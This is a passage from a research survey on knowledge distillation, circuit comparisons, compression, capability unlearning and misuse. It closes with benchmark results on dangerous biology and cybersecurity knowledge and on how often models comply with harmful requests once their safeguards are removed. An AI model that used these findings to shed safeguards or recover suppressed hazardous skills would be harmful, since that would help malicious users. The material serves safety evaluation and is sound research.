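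### Students and untaught models of the same size

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, made this comparison with models of 1.7 billion parameters. Every model trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, with the same random seed and the same data order. The loss mixed ordinary next-token training with imitation of the teacher's probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) × next-token loss + α × KL divergence from the teacher

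Setting α to 0 gives ordinary pretraining. Lu and Liu tried six higher values of α with each of 24 teachers and reported the best result. The table gives the average relative gain over the untaught model on 15 tests in which a model chooses among given answers:

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
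| 50 billion | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 billion | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The model trained without a teacher averaged 40.1%, so even a relative gain of 4.3% is only about 1.7 points. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher on 100 billion tokens did about as well, at 41.9%, and reached 43.2% with 300 billion tokens. A teacher therefore helped the student learn more from the same text, but the student did no better than a model of the same size trained for longer without one.

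The smallest gains may be noise. Two 3.8-billion-parameter models trained without a teacher on 50 billion tokens, using different seeds, differed by 0.7 points. Choosing the best of six values of α also inflates the results. Perplexity on text unlike the training data improved more, by up to 8.9%.

Other work found a bigger benefit from distillation in some model families. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compares students with baselines, which are models of the same size fine-tuned without a teacher. On web text, the OLMo 2 teacher had a loss of 3.41, the baseline 3.67 and the student 3.44, so distillation closed 88% of the gap between baseline and teacher. It closed 81% in Qwen3 but only 17% in Pythia.

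These comparisons measure loss and average accuracy, which cannot show whether a student has a particular capability that a comparable model trained without a teacher lacks. None of Lu and Liu's 15 tests measures instruction following. Their results don't show whether a good teacher can make a capability appear in a smaller model than it otherwise would.

### Circuits in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLPs that carry out a task. Researchers have compared circuits most closely in GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and its student DistilGPT-2, which has 6 layers and 82 million. The student's developers copied every other layer from GPT-2, then trained the smaller model on ordinary text and the teacher's probabilities. DistilGPT-2 therefore resembles a layer-pruned model after recovery training more than a student trained from random weights.

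Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested two tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 were already known. In the name task, a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. DistilGPT-2 may favor whichever name occurs more often, but the researchers did not test this. GPT-2 has heads in its last three layers that attend to the right name and copy it. The researchers found no such heads in DistilGPT-2.

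In the year task, a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a later year. Accuracy fell only from 94.0% in GPT-2 to 87.3% in DistilGPT-2. GPT-2 relies on head 1 of layer 9 to compare the years, and head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2 had almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that this circuit moved to an earlier layer during distillation, but that the name circuit needed more successive steps than DistilGPT-2's six layers allow.

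The surviving head has a simpler explanation. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied the same two models on continuing a sequence of numbers and matched three heads by function:

| Function | Head in GPT-2 | Head in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 |
| Moving them to the end of the prompt | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 |
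| Finding the last number, to compute the next | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 |

Each layer has 12 heads in no meaningful order, so if the student had learned these functions from scratch, all three head numbers would match the teacher's by chance about once in 1,728 cases. The student's heads are almost certainly the copies it started with, preserved through training. This shows that distillation can leave a useful component intact, but it is poor evidence that a student rebuilds its teacher's circuits.

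The copying also makes the name result harder to interpret. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for the early parts of the name circuit at the same layer numbers as in GPT-2, but copying had changed most of the layers' numbers, so some of their interventions may have tested the wrong heads. Haskins and Adams also found that DistilGPT-2 preferred the wrong name on average, so the failure itself is well supported. But researchers would need a six-layer model trained without a teacher to tell whether distillation, depth or the missing layers caused it.

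### Dependence on fewer components

On the number task, DistilGPT-2 depended more on individual heads than GPT-2 did. When Haskins and Adams disabled the head that detects numbers, the preference for the right answer fell by 33% in GPT-2 and 88% in the student. Disabling the head that moves the numbers lowered it by 42% in GPT-2 and 73% in the student. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the student's preference started weaker, at 3.75 in log-odds compared with 6.12 for GPT-2. In absolute terms, disabling the head that moves the numbers lowered the preference by about 2.5 in GPT-2 and about 2.7 in the student.

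The student also merged the work of two GPT-2 MLPs into one. The student had no counterpart to another MLP that pushed GPT-2 toward repeating the last number instead of giving the next one, so some of what distillation discarded was harmful.

A larger pair gave a similar result. In Minitron 4B, NVIDIA's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B with half the layers, disabling a component damaged performance on the number task 2.6 times as much, on average, as in Llama. Part of the difference arises because a model with half the layers spreads a task over fewer components. Haskins and Adams attribute the fragility to the smaller number of parameters, which leaves less room for backups. If they are right, a model of the same size trained without distillation might be just as fragile.

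*Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes a method that goes beyond matching outputs by training a student to reproduce chosen teacher circuits directly. The student is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the teacher is an 8-billion-parameter one.

### A test of lineage

If distillation left a lasting mark on a student's activations, the activations of distilled models should differ from those of models trained without a teacher. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested one version of this idea on 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". A model's truth direction is the main direction in which its activations differ between the true and false sentences.

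Vicidomini computed a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer, and measured the angles between them. The pattern of angles was similar across models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. Vicidomini had registered in advance the hypothesis that this similarity came from shared distillation lineage. Models trained from scratch without a teacher should then have agreed less with the rest:

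| Model | Training | Average agreement with the other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | No teacher | 0.817 |
| OLMo 2 1B | No teacher | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pruned, then distilled | 0.789 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Distilled | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pruned, then distilled | 0.761 |

The models trained without distillation agreed slightly more than the distilled ones. Models from the same family tend to agree with each other, but this was true even of OLMo 2, the only member of its family in the set. This is good evidence that distillation did not create the shared pattern.

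There is weaker evidence that distillation has no effect at all on how models represent truth. Vicidomini also compared TinyLlama with Llama 3.2 1B, which has the same architecture and nearly the same size. A probe separated true from false statements equally well in both, with an AUROC of 0.831. But the two models also trained on different text, and Llama 3.2 1B began as part of a larger model, so opposing effects could have canceled out. The exact match is also partly luck, since the test used 250 sentence pairs and had a sampling error of about 0.022.

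### Two ways of distilling the same base model

How a model was distilled may matter more than whether it had a teacher. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared two distillation methods in *aiXamine*, using the same base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. In R1 distillation, DeepSeek trained these models on text written by its large reasoning model, R1. The other method, IDA, produced the Cogito models. According to Deniz and colleagues, IDA also corrects the student on text the student generates.

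The researchers gave the models 50 sentiment questions with misleading edits and recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each prompt. They then measured the cosine similarity between each distilled model and its own base model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions:

| Base model | After IDA | After R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.09 |
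| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.53 | 0.07 |

R1 distillation also lowered a score for robustness to misleading edits from 56.9 to 2.6. IDA lowered the score moderately in Llama and raised it in Qwen. Deniz and colleagues argue that training a student only on a teacher's exact text makes it overconfident, so small changes in a prompt can flip its answer.

A change in output format could explain both results. The measured activations determine the model's next token. A reasoning model probably begins by writing out its reasoning, while the base model goes straight to an answer, so their activations could differ sharply even if both models know the same things about the question. The robustness tests offer only a few possible answers, so guessing should score far more than 2.6%. Unless the edits fooled the model almost every time, most of its responses were probably not in a usable form. Comparing earlier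 layers, or accepting any response that contains the right answer, would help distinguish a change of format from a loss of robustness.

### Distilled, pruned and quantized reasoning models

*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with smaller models distilled from it, then compressed both. The reasoning average covers competition mathematics, a logic test and a test of reasoning about time. The last column shows the share of exactly correct answers to questions that require the model to combine several facts from memory.

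| Model | Competition mathematics | Reasoning average | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671B | 73.3 | 83.1 | 17.0 |
| R1 at 2.51 bits | 76.7 | 84.8 | 17.0 |
| R1 at 1.58 bits | 66.7 | 78.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama student, 70B | 65.6 | 81.8 | 13.3 |
| The same at 4 bits (GPTQ) | 66.7 | 81.2 | 10.3 |
| The same at 3 bits (GPTQ) | 46.7 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| The same with half its weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 23.3 | 64.2 | 6.7 |
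| Qwen student, 32B | 64.4 | 82.2 | 2.7 |
| The same at 4 bits (GPTQ) | 68.9 | 83.0 | 4.0 |
| The same with half its weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 25.6 | 66.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama student, 8B | 42.2 | 65.2 | 0.0 |

The two largest students came close to R1 on reasoning with about a tenth and a twentieth of its parameters. Quantizing R1 to 2.51 bits preserved its scores even better, but the quantized model still takes up about 210 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the 70B student at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The quantized model scored higher than the original R1 on the mathematics test, but only by one problem out of 30.

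Pruning half the weights did much more damage than 4-bit quantization, but most of that damage doesn't show in the average reasoning score. The pruned 70B student kept about a third of its score in competition mathematics, while its score on the test about time fell only from 99.9% to 97.6%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge depends more on the number of weights than reasoning does. The students' weak recall fits this, but it doesn't show that distillation removed any knowledge. Their factual knowledge comes mostly from the pretraining of the Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek started from, and the table has no scores for those models before distillation. Recall also doesn't depend only on the number of weights, since rounding the 70B student to 3 bits cut its recall by almost two thirds without removing any weights.

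Some distilled reasoning models are also sensitive to compression of a single matrix. When Zhang and colleagues rounded only the matrix that feeds into the last layer's MLP to 3 bits, average accuracy fell by 16.3%. This resembles DistilGPT-2's dependence on a few attention heads, but attributing it to distillation would require showing that the same rounding does less harm to the original Llama or Qwen model.

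### Instruction following in Minitron

On knowledge tests, distillation after pruning does much better than pruning alone. Von Rad and colleagues tested two Minitron students of Llama 3.1 8B, one with half the layers and one with narrower layers. The table shows how much of Llama's score each kept, with MMLU corrected for guessing:

| Student | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Instruction following (IFBench) |
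|---|---|---|---|
| Half the layers | 99% | 39% | 49% |
| Narrower layers | 91% | 67% | 45% |

Pruning with Wanda had the opposite effect, damaging Llama's corrected MMLU score more than its IFBench score. The students' low IFBench scores may mostly reflect missing instruction tuning, which is a likelier explanation than distillation preserving knowledge at the expense of instruction following. Haskins and Adams list the checkpoint with half the layers as a base model, whereas von Rad and colleagues generally used instruct models.

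The gap in mathematics between the two students is more informative, because both went through the same distillation. The student with fewer layers did much worse, which supports Faumi and Sumanathilaka's suggestion that shallow students lose the most performance on tasks with many successive steps.

### Heavy reuse of the same text

A student can also lose abilities because its training data has too little variety. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* fine-tuned Gemma 3 models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on answers written by a teacher. It kept the training total at about 200,000 tokens and varied how often the same text recurred.

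When the students saw each piece of text about twelve times, their loss on question answering rose by 0.29, 2.55 and 4.85 nats, from the smallest student to the largest. For the largest, the typical probability of a token in the reference answer fell to less than a hundredth of its former value. With nine times as much distinct text and the same total amount of text, the loss fell by nearly 1 nat in all three.

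Heavy reuse also hurt performance on three other sets of questions, including new ones from the same source. More varied text reduced the harm on all three but led to a net improvement only on the questions from the same source. A student can therefore appear to gain a general ability when it has mainly adapted to one kind of question.

The size of these effects depends on the training settings. Doubling the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001 made the damage to mathematics and programming about ten times as large. The researchers compared each student with its own starting point, so it is unclear whether the same amount of repetition would do as much harm without a teacher. They also used far less text than Lu and Liu, who trained on 50 billion tokens without repeating any.

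### The confound in size comparisons

Distillation complicates the search for size thresholds because the small models in some families, such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, are themselves students of larger models. Vicidomini notes that Google trained the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models on a larger teacher's predictions.

Distillation can bias a scaling curve in either direction. A teacher raises the scores of small models, which can hide a threshold. In Lu and Liu's experiment, models trained without a teacher scored 40.1% at 1.7 billion parameters and 42.2% at 3.8 billion. The best teacher would have closed about four fifths of that gap, so the larger size would have seemed to add almost nothing.

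Pruning before distillation can instead create a threshold. If we treat DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 as two sizes of one family, accuracy on the name task jumps from 35% at 82 million parameters to 95% at 124 million. The jump might not reflect what a model of 82 million parameters can learn, since the smaller model had lost half its layers.

Several results on model internals don't separate the effect of size from that of distillation. Llama 3.2 1B could not locate an injected concept before fine-tuning, while the 3B model could, but both had been pruned and distilled. In Gemma 2, the signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use weakened between the 2B and 27B models, but Google trained the smaller sizes with a teacher, which may have contributed. The Qwen3 models in which researchers traced latent planning allow a better comparison across sizes, at least in their base versions, which shared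 the same pretraining stages. Pythia is safer still for such comparisons, because its developers trained every size from scratch.

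## Removing one chosen capability on purpose

Compression is meant to make a model smaller, and any loss of capabilities is a side effect. Some researchers instead try to remove one capability and keep the others, which is called unlearning. This is the most direct test of whether capabilities are separable. If programming had its own set of neurons, for example, deleting them would end a model's ability to program and change nothing else. In practice, unlearning may damage other capabilities too. It may also only suppress the target capability, which then stays in the weights and returns after a little more training.

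### Selective pruning

Ordinary pruning deletes the neurons that matter least overall. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, deleted the neurons that matter much more for one kind of text than for another. Their method needs a forget set, which contains examples of the capability to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of what to keep. In the main experiment, the forget set was computer code and the retain set was general text with most of the code filtered out. The method has five steps:

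1. Run both sets through the model and record the activation of every MLP neuron.
2. For each set, average the absolute size of each neuron's activation. This is the neuron's importance for that set. Most neurons stay near zero on most inputs, so a large activation suggests that the neuron is contributing something.
3. Divide the importance for the forget set by the importance for the retain set, after adding a tiny constant to the latter to avoid division by zero.
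4. Rank the neurons by this ratio and delete the top 2% by setting their weights to zero.
5. Measure the activations again and repeat, because other parts of a model sometimes take over the work of deleted ones.

Suppose a model had only these four neurons:

| Neuron | Importance for code | Importance for other text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
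| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The method would delete A first and then C, although C is hardly ever active. Neuron B is the most active on code, but the method keeps it because it is nearly as active on other text. If a skill depends mostly on neurons like B, the method has to either leave much of the skill intact or damage other skills.

Pochinkov and Schoots cut next-token accuracy on code by about 35% in OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, while accuracy on other text fell by 5%. When they cut accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on other text fell by 20%. The loss on other text grew proportionally faster than the loss on code, as one would expect if the method runs out of specialized neurons and starts deleting shared ones.

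The two kinds of text were easier to separate in some models than in others. The largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on other text was 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B but only 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, a training method that silences random neurons at each step, caused this difference. Meta used dropout to train OPT, but Pythia's developers did not use it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make separation harder by making neurons more redundant. The two families also differ in training data, so this explanation needs a test in which only dropout varies. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code from general text.

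Removing toxic language did much less damage to general performance. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large lowered the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%, and raised its perplexity on ordinary text only from 18.0 to 18.5. But toxicity is more a tendency than a capability, and a model can lose it without losing any skill.

Next-token accuracy can't show what kind of ability the models lost. Pochinkov and Schoots point out that pruning might remove knowledge of programming, or only the ability to handle text laid out like code. They did not test how much retraining would restore the lost ability. They expected deletion to be more thorough than methods that hide a behavior, but models can quickly relearn concepts after losing the neurons for them.

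### Blocking a skill

Later work found neurons like B in a real model. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, describe two neurons in Google's Gemma 2B that responded strongly to programming keywords but also to numbers. They argue that deleting such neurons would harm the model's other abilities, and developed methods that do not change the weights.

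The more successful one recognizes questions that call for the unwanted skill. Li and colleagues ran school mathematics problems through a model and recorded the activations of all the MLP neurons in a layer at the last token of each problem. For each neuron they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which together define a box with one side per neuron:

μ − ασ < activation < μ + ασ

When a new prompt's activations all fall inside the box, the system stops the model and returns a fixed message. α sets the size of the box. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the mathematics problems, and the box could grow to α = 20 before it included any programming problems. In most tests, scores on the unwanted skill fell by more than 80%, while those on other skills and on MMLU fell by less than 10%.

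This separation is much cleaner than that of selective pruning, but only because it separates questions instead of skills. The model can still do mathematics, since none of its weights have changed. It evidently represents mathematics and programming problems differently, but it may use many of the same neurons to solve them. The two sets of problems also came from benchmarks with different styles, so the box may partly be separating them by style.

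### Overlap between skills

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) measured overlap directly in small networks, using parity tasks like those in Michaud's earlier work on discrete skills. Each network learned six simple skills, each the parity of three particular bits, and two compound skills, each the parity of the nine bits used by three of the simple skills. The researchers then deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first compound skill, removing as many as they could while a short period of retraining still restored that skill.

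If the two compound skills had used different neurons, this procedure should have removed the second one. But a short period of retraining often restored part of the second skill as well. That retraining was too short to teach a compound skill from scratch, so the remaining neurons must have held some of it. The amount of overlap depended strongly on the random seed. In some networks, the same procedure removed the second skill completely, so chance can partly determine whether two skills are separable.

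Skills can also overlap because one is built from others. In a related experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on four simple skills and a compound of all four, and 27 of them learned the compound. When they trained 40 networks on the compound alone, none learned it, even after two billion examples. If a network computes a compound skill from simpler ones, removing the simpler ones also removes the compound. They stress that the task is contrived and that real skills may depend on each other less.

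Additional training can reduce overlap. The researchers trained the networks further on the first compound skill, with a penalty added to the loss:

total loss = loss on the wanted skill + λ × Σ ‖θ_g‖, summed over all neurons g

Here θ_g lists the weights into and out of neuron g, ‖θ_g‖ is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 adds √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0 to the sum. If the same two weights belonged to different neurons, they would add 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Training therefore favors concentrating a skill in a few neurons and shrinking the weights of the rest to zero. In the network the researchers show in detail, they could then delete more neurons without losing the first skill, and none of the retraining they tried restored the second.

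Something similar works for narrow behaviors in language models. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed the least important connections between a model's components and trained a small add-on so that the remaining connections reproduced the original outputs. The method covered four behaviors, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the best existing method found in the unmodified models. The same search without the training gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so the training had moved the computation, which means that how widely a behavior is spread through a model is not fixed. However, all four behaviors concern the choice of a single token, which is far narrower than programming.

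Michaud and colleagues found little sign of specialized neurons for a broader skill, predicting Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B by deleting either the parts that seemed least important for Python or parts chosen at random, then retrained each version on Python code. After moderate retraining, both versions predicted Python equally well. If the model's knowledge of Python were stored in a separate set of neurons, sparing those neurons should have given the first version a lasting advantage.

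This result can still be consistent with the one for OPT, where deleting selected neurons hurt code far more than other text. Pochinkov and Schoots measured the damage right after deleting the neurons, while Michaud and colleagues measured it after retraining. Some neurons may contribute more to code than to other text, so losing them hurts code more at first, but enough of the skill may lie elsewhere for retraining to rebuild it. In the Python experiment, the researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know which other skills the models lost.

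### Suppression followed by distillation

Distillation can remove a skill without anyone having to find its neurons. A student learns from its teacher's outputs, so if the teacher never shows a skill, a student with new weights can't learn it from the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that one can't tell from a model's outputs alone whether it still has a skill.

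Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the English-only model's probabilities. To find out which models still had some knowledge of Korean, they measured how quickly each one learned the language with further training.

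The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model and the model that had started from random weights learned it, and those two learned at about the same speed. All three had nearly the same outputs beforehand, so the difference must come from what the formerly bilingual model's weights still contained. An arithmetic experiment that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction gave the same result.

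A developer who wants to remove a capability doesn't usually have a model that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues replaced the English-only teacher with a model trained to suppress the unwanted skill. They tried three existing methods. On the forget set, one raises the model's loss, another pushes its predictions toward equal probabilities for all tokens, and the third pushes its internal activations in a random direction. All three also train the model to preserve its performance on the retain set. They then distilled each suppressed model into a student that started with random weights.

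In every case, the student relearned the missing skill more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The slowdown was smallest when the suppression had worked badly. In arithmetic, the teacher produced by the third method correctly answered only 62% of the problems it was supposed to still solve, and 6.8% of those it was supposed to forget. For the second method, these figures were 80% and 1.3%, and the student relearned more slowly than the third method's student.

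#### The cost of starting over

Training a student from random weights costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It changes every weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the student starts from random weights. The researchers used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 in several comparisons. With those values, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the damage came from shrinking the weights, and the amount of noise made little difference. Distillation then continued until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skill, or had trained on all the pretraining data once.

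The researchers scored the result by how far it closed the gap between suppression and never having learned the skill:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

Each P is a model's performance on the unwanted skill after further training, and the filtered model trained without the unwanted material. Suppose further training brought a suppressed model to 80% on multiplication, a filtered model to 20% and an UNDO model to 35%. The robustness would be (35 − 80) / (20 − 80), or 0.75.

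More damage made the model more robust but took more compute to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 to improve meaningfully. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document. For a large model, however, 60% of the cost of pretraining is still a great deal of money.

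The most realistic test used Gemma 2 2B and a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made knowledge of both subjects harder to relearn, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance of robustness and general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, which used only about 300 million tokens, equivalent to 0.015% of the model's original pretraining data. More text might repair the general loss, but they did not test this.

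Lee and colleagues suggest that developers who already distill their models could suppress the unwanted skill first with little extra work. How much this would help remove the skill probably depends on the student's starting weights. A student that starts as a pruned copy of its teacher might keep parts of the suppressed skill, just as DistilGPT-2 kept some of GPT-2's attention heads.

### Leaving the material out of training

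Filtering leaves no hidden remnants of a skill if the model never learns it. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more training after pretraining.

Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as this later training grew. As Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to security content in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal, on a test that requires working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases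 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the predecessor's score:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The later training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The scoring may understate the effect, because the test counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a single attempt would succeed about 54% of the time without the removal and 43% with it. Even so, the released model was far better at these tasks than Kimi K3.

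*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute, also found a high level of remaining skill. On three simulated networks, the released Kimi model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. This result doesn't indicate how much skill the removal took away.

One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so the model probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security during pretraining. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, never trained their English-only model on the Korean text. The other likely reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw takes general programming skill, which Moonshot kept training. If hacking relies largely on ordinary programming skills, removing examples of it leaves most of the needed skills in place. Moonshot's comparison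 can't separate these explanations. That would require a second model with the same material also removed from pretraining.

### Instruction following as a target

Removing a capability has worked best when the model's other tasks didn't require it. For example, a model can write English without knowing Korean, and add without knowing how to multiply. Separating Python from other code was harder, as was separating hacking from programming. By that standard, instruction following should be among the hardest capabilities to remove, because people phrase so many other tasks as instructions.

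An experiment that removes only instruction following is hard to define. Pochinkov and Schoots note that their method works only when a dataset neatly captures the capability. Code and Korean text are easy to collect and to leave out of a retain set. Instruction following is harder to separate, because a mathematics problem, a request for a translation and a question about history all ask the model to do something. A model that had lost only instruction following could fail all three while still knowing the mathematics, the language and the history. Researchers could try a narrower target, such as obeying limits on length or format, and use the same requests without those limits as the retain set, but none of these experiments did.

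Distilling the model into a new student might not remove instruction following for long either. Even if the teacher's instruction following had been suppressed, a student that learned from it to predict ordinary text would probably also learn which responses fit which requests, as base models do. Brief tuning could then restore the behavior. Lasting removal might therefore require making the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which would damage most of its other capabilities too.

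## Consequences for misuse

The findings on size and compression support two opposed arguments about misuse. According to the first, small and compressed models are safer:

1. Serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon, takes many correct steps in a row, and only large models can manage that.
2. Compression destroys such capabilities first.
3. A small or compressed model is therefore of little use to a malicious person.

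According to the second, compression makes misuse easier:

1. A compressed model keeps most of the original's knowledge.
2. It refuses harmful requests less often.
3. It runs on cheap hardware that the user controls, so no company can monitor it or switch it off.

The arguments also involve different comparisons, the first between a compressed model and the large original, and the second between a compressed model and other models that would run on the same computer.

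### Dangerous knowledge by model size

If dangerous knowledge appeared only in large models, the first argument would be on firm ground. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured such knowledge at ten sizes in two families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, used multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in weapons and attacks. They took the most probable option as the answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. A separate test measured how often the models complied with openly harmful requests, first with their safeguards intact and then without them. The compliance figures below are for requests about biological weapons, and the last column gives the highest rate in any version without safeguards:

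| Instruct model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | Complied, with safeguards | Complied, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.36 | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.40 | 3% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.57 | 18% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.62 | 3% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.34 | 74% | 66% |
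| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.41 | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 21% | 98% |

Knowledge rises gradually with model size in both families, with no threshold. Even the smallest model knows a fair amount of the biology, since it scores well above the 0.25 that guessing earns. The raw scores understate the effect of size. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, Llama's biology score rises from 0.43 at 1 billion parameters to 0.80 at 405 billion, and its cybersecurity score rises from 0.15 to 0.49.

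Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate what they call effective dangerous capabilities. Multiplying the figures in the table gives Llama without safeguards a score of 0.38 at 1 billion parameters, 0.72 at 8 billion and 0.81 at 70 billion. They conclude that the gap between models with and without safeguards widens with scale. However, the product overstates the capabilities of small models, because a model that guessed every answer and never refused would still score 0.25.

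Small models are not reliably safer with their safeguards in place either. The smallest Qwen model complied with about three quarters of the harmful requests as released, which gives it a value of 0.38, the same as the 1-billion-parameter Llama model without safeguards. Refusal improved with size in Qwen but not in Llama. *aiXamine* (Deniz et al.) found that safety scores leveled off near 4 billion parameters, so if larger models are generally safer, that may hold only up to about that size.

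These results refute the idea that dangerous knowledge appears only above a certain model size. They leave the first premise largely untested, because answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than completing a harmful project. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic high-risk requests with expert answers, and they note that publishing one could be dangerous.

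*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies and criminals who used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to run much of their hacking. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved the company's most capable models, which also have stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Serious misuse therefore doesn't require the best model. But Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, and even Haiku is far more capable than the small open models in the table.

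### What fits on the same hardware

A compressed large model can score higher on knowledge tests than a small uncompressed model that needs about the same memory. At 4 bits per weight, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model takes up about 16 gigabytes, roughly as much as the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. In the FAR.AI tests, which used unquantized models, the larger model scored 0.81 on biology and 0.61 on cybersecurity, against 0.75 and 0.53 for the smaller one. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, 4-bit models kept nearly all of their MMLU scores, so the larger model would probably keep most of its lead at 4 bits.

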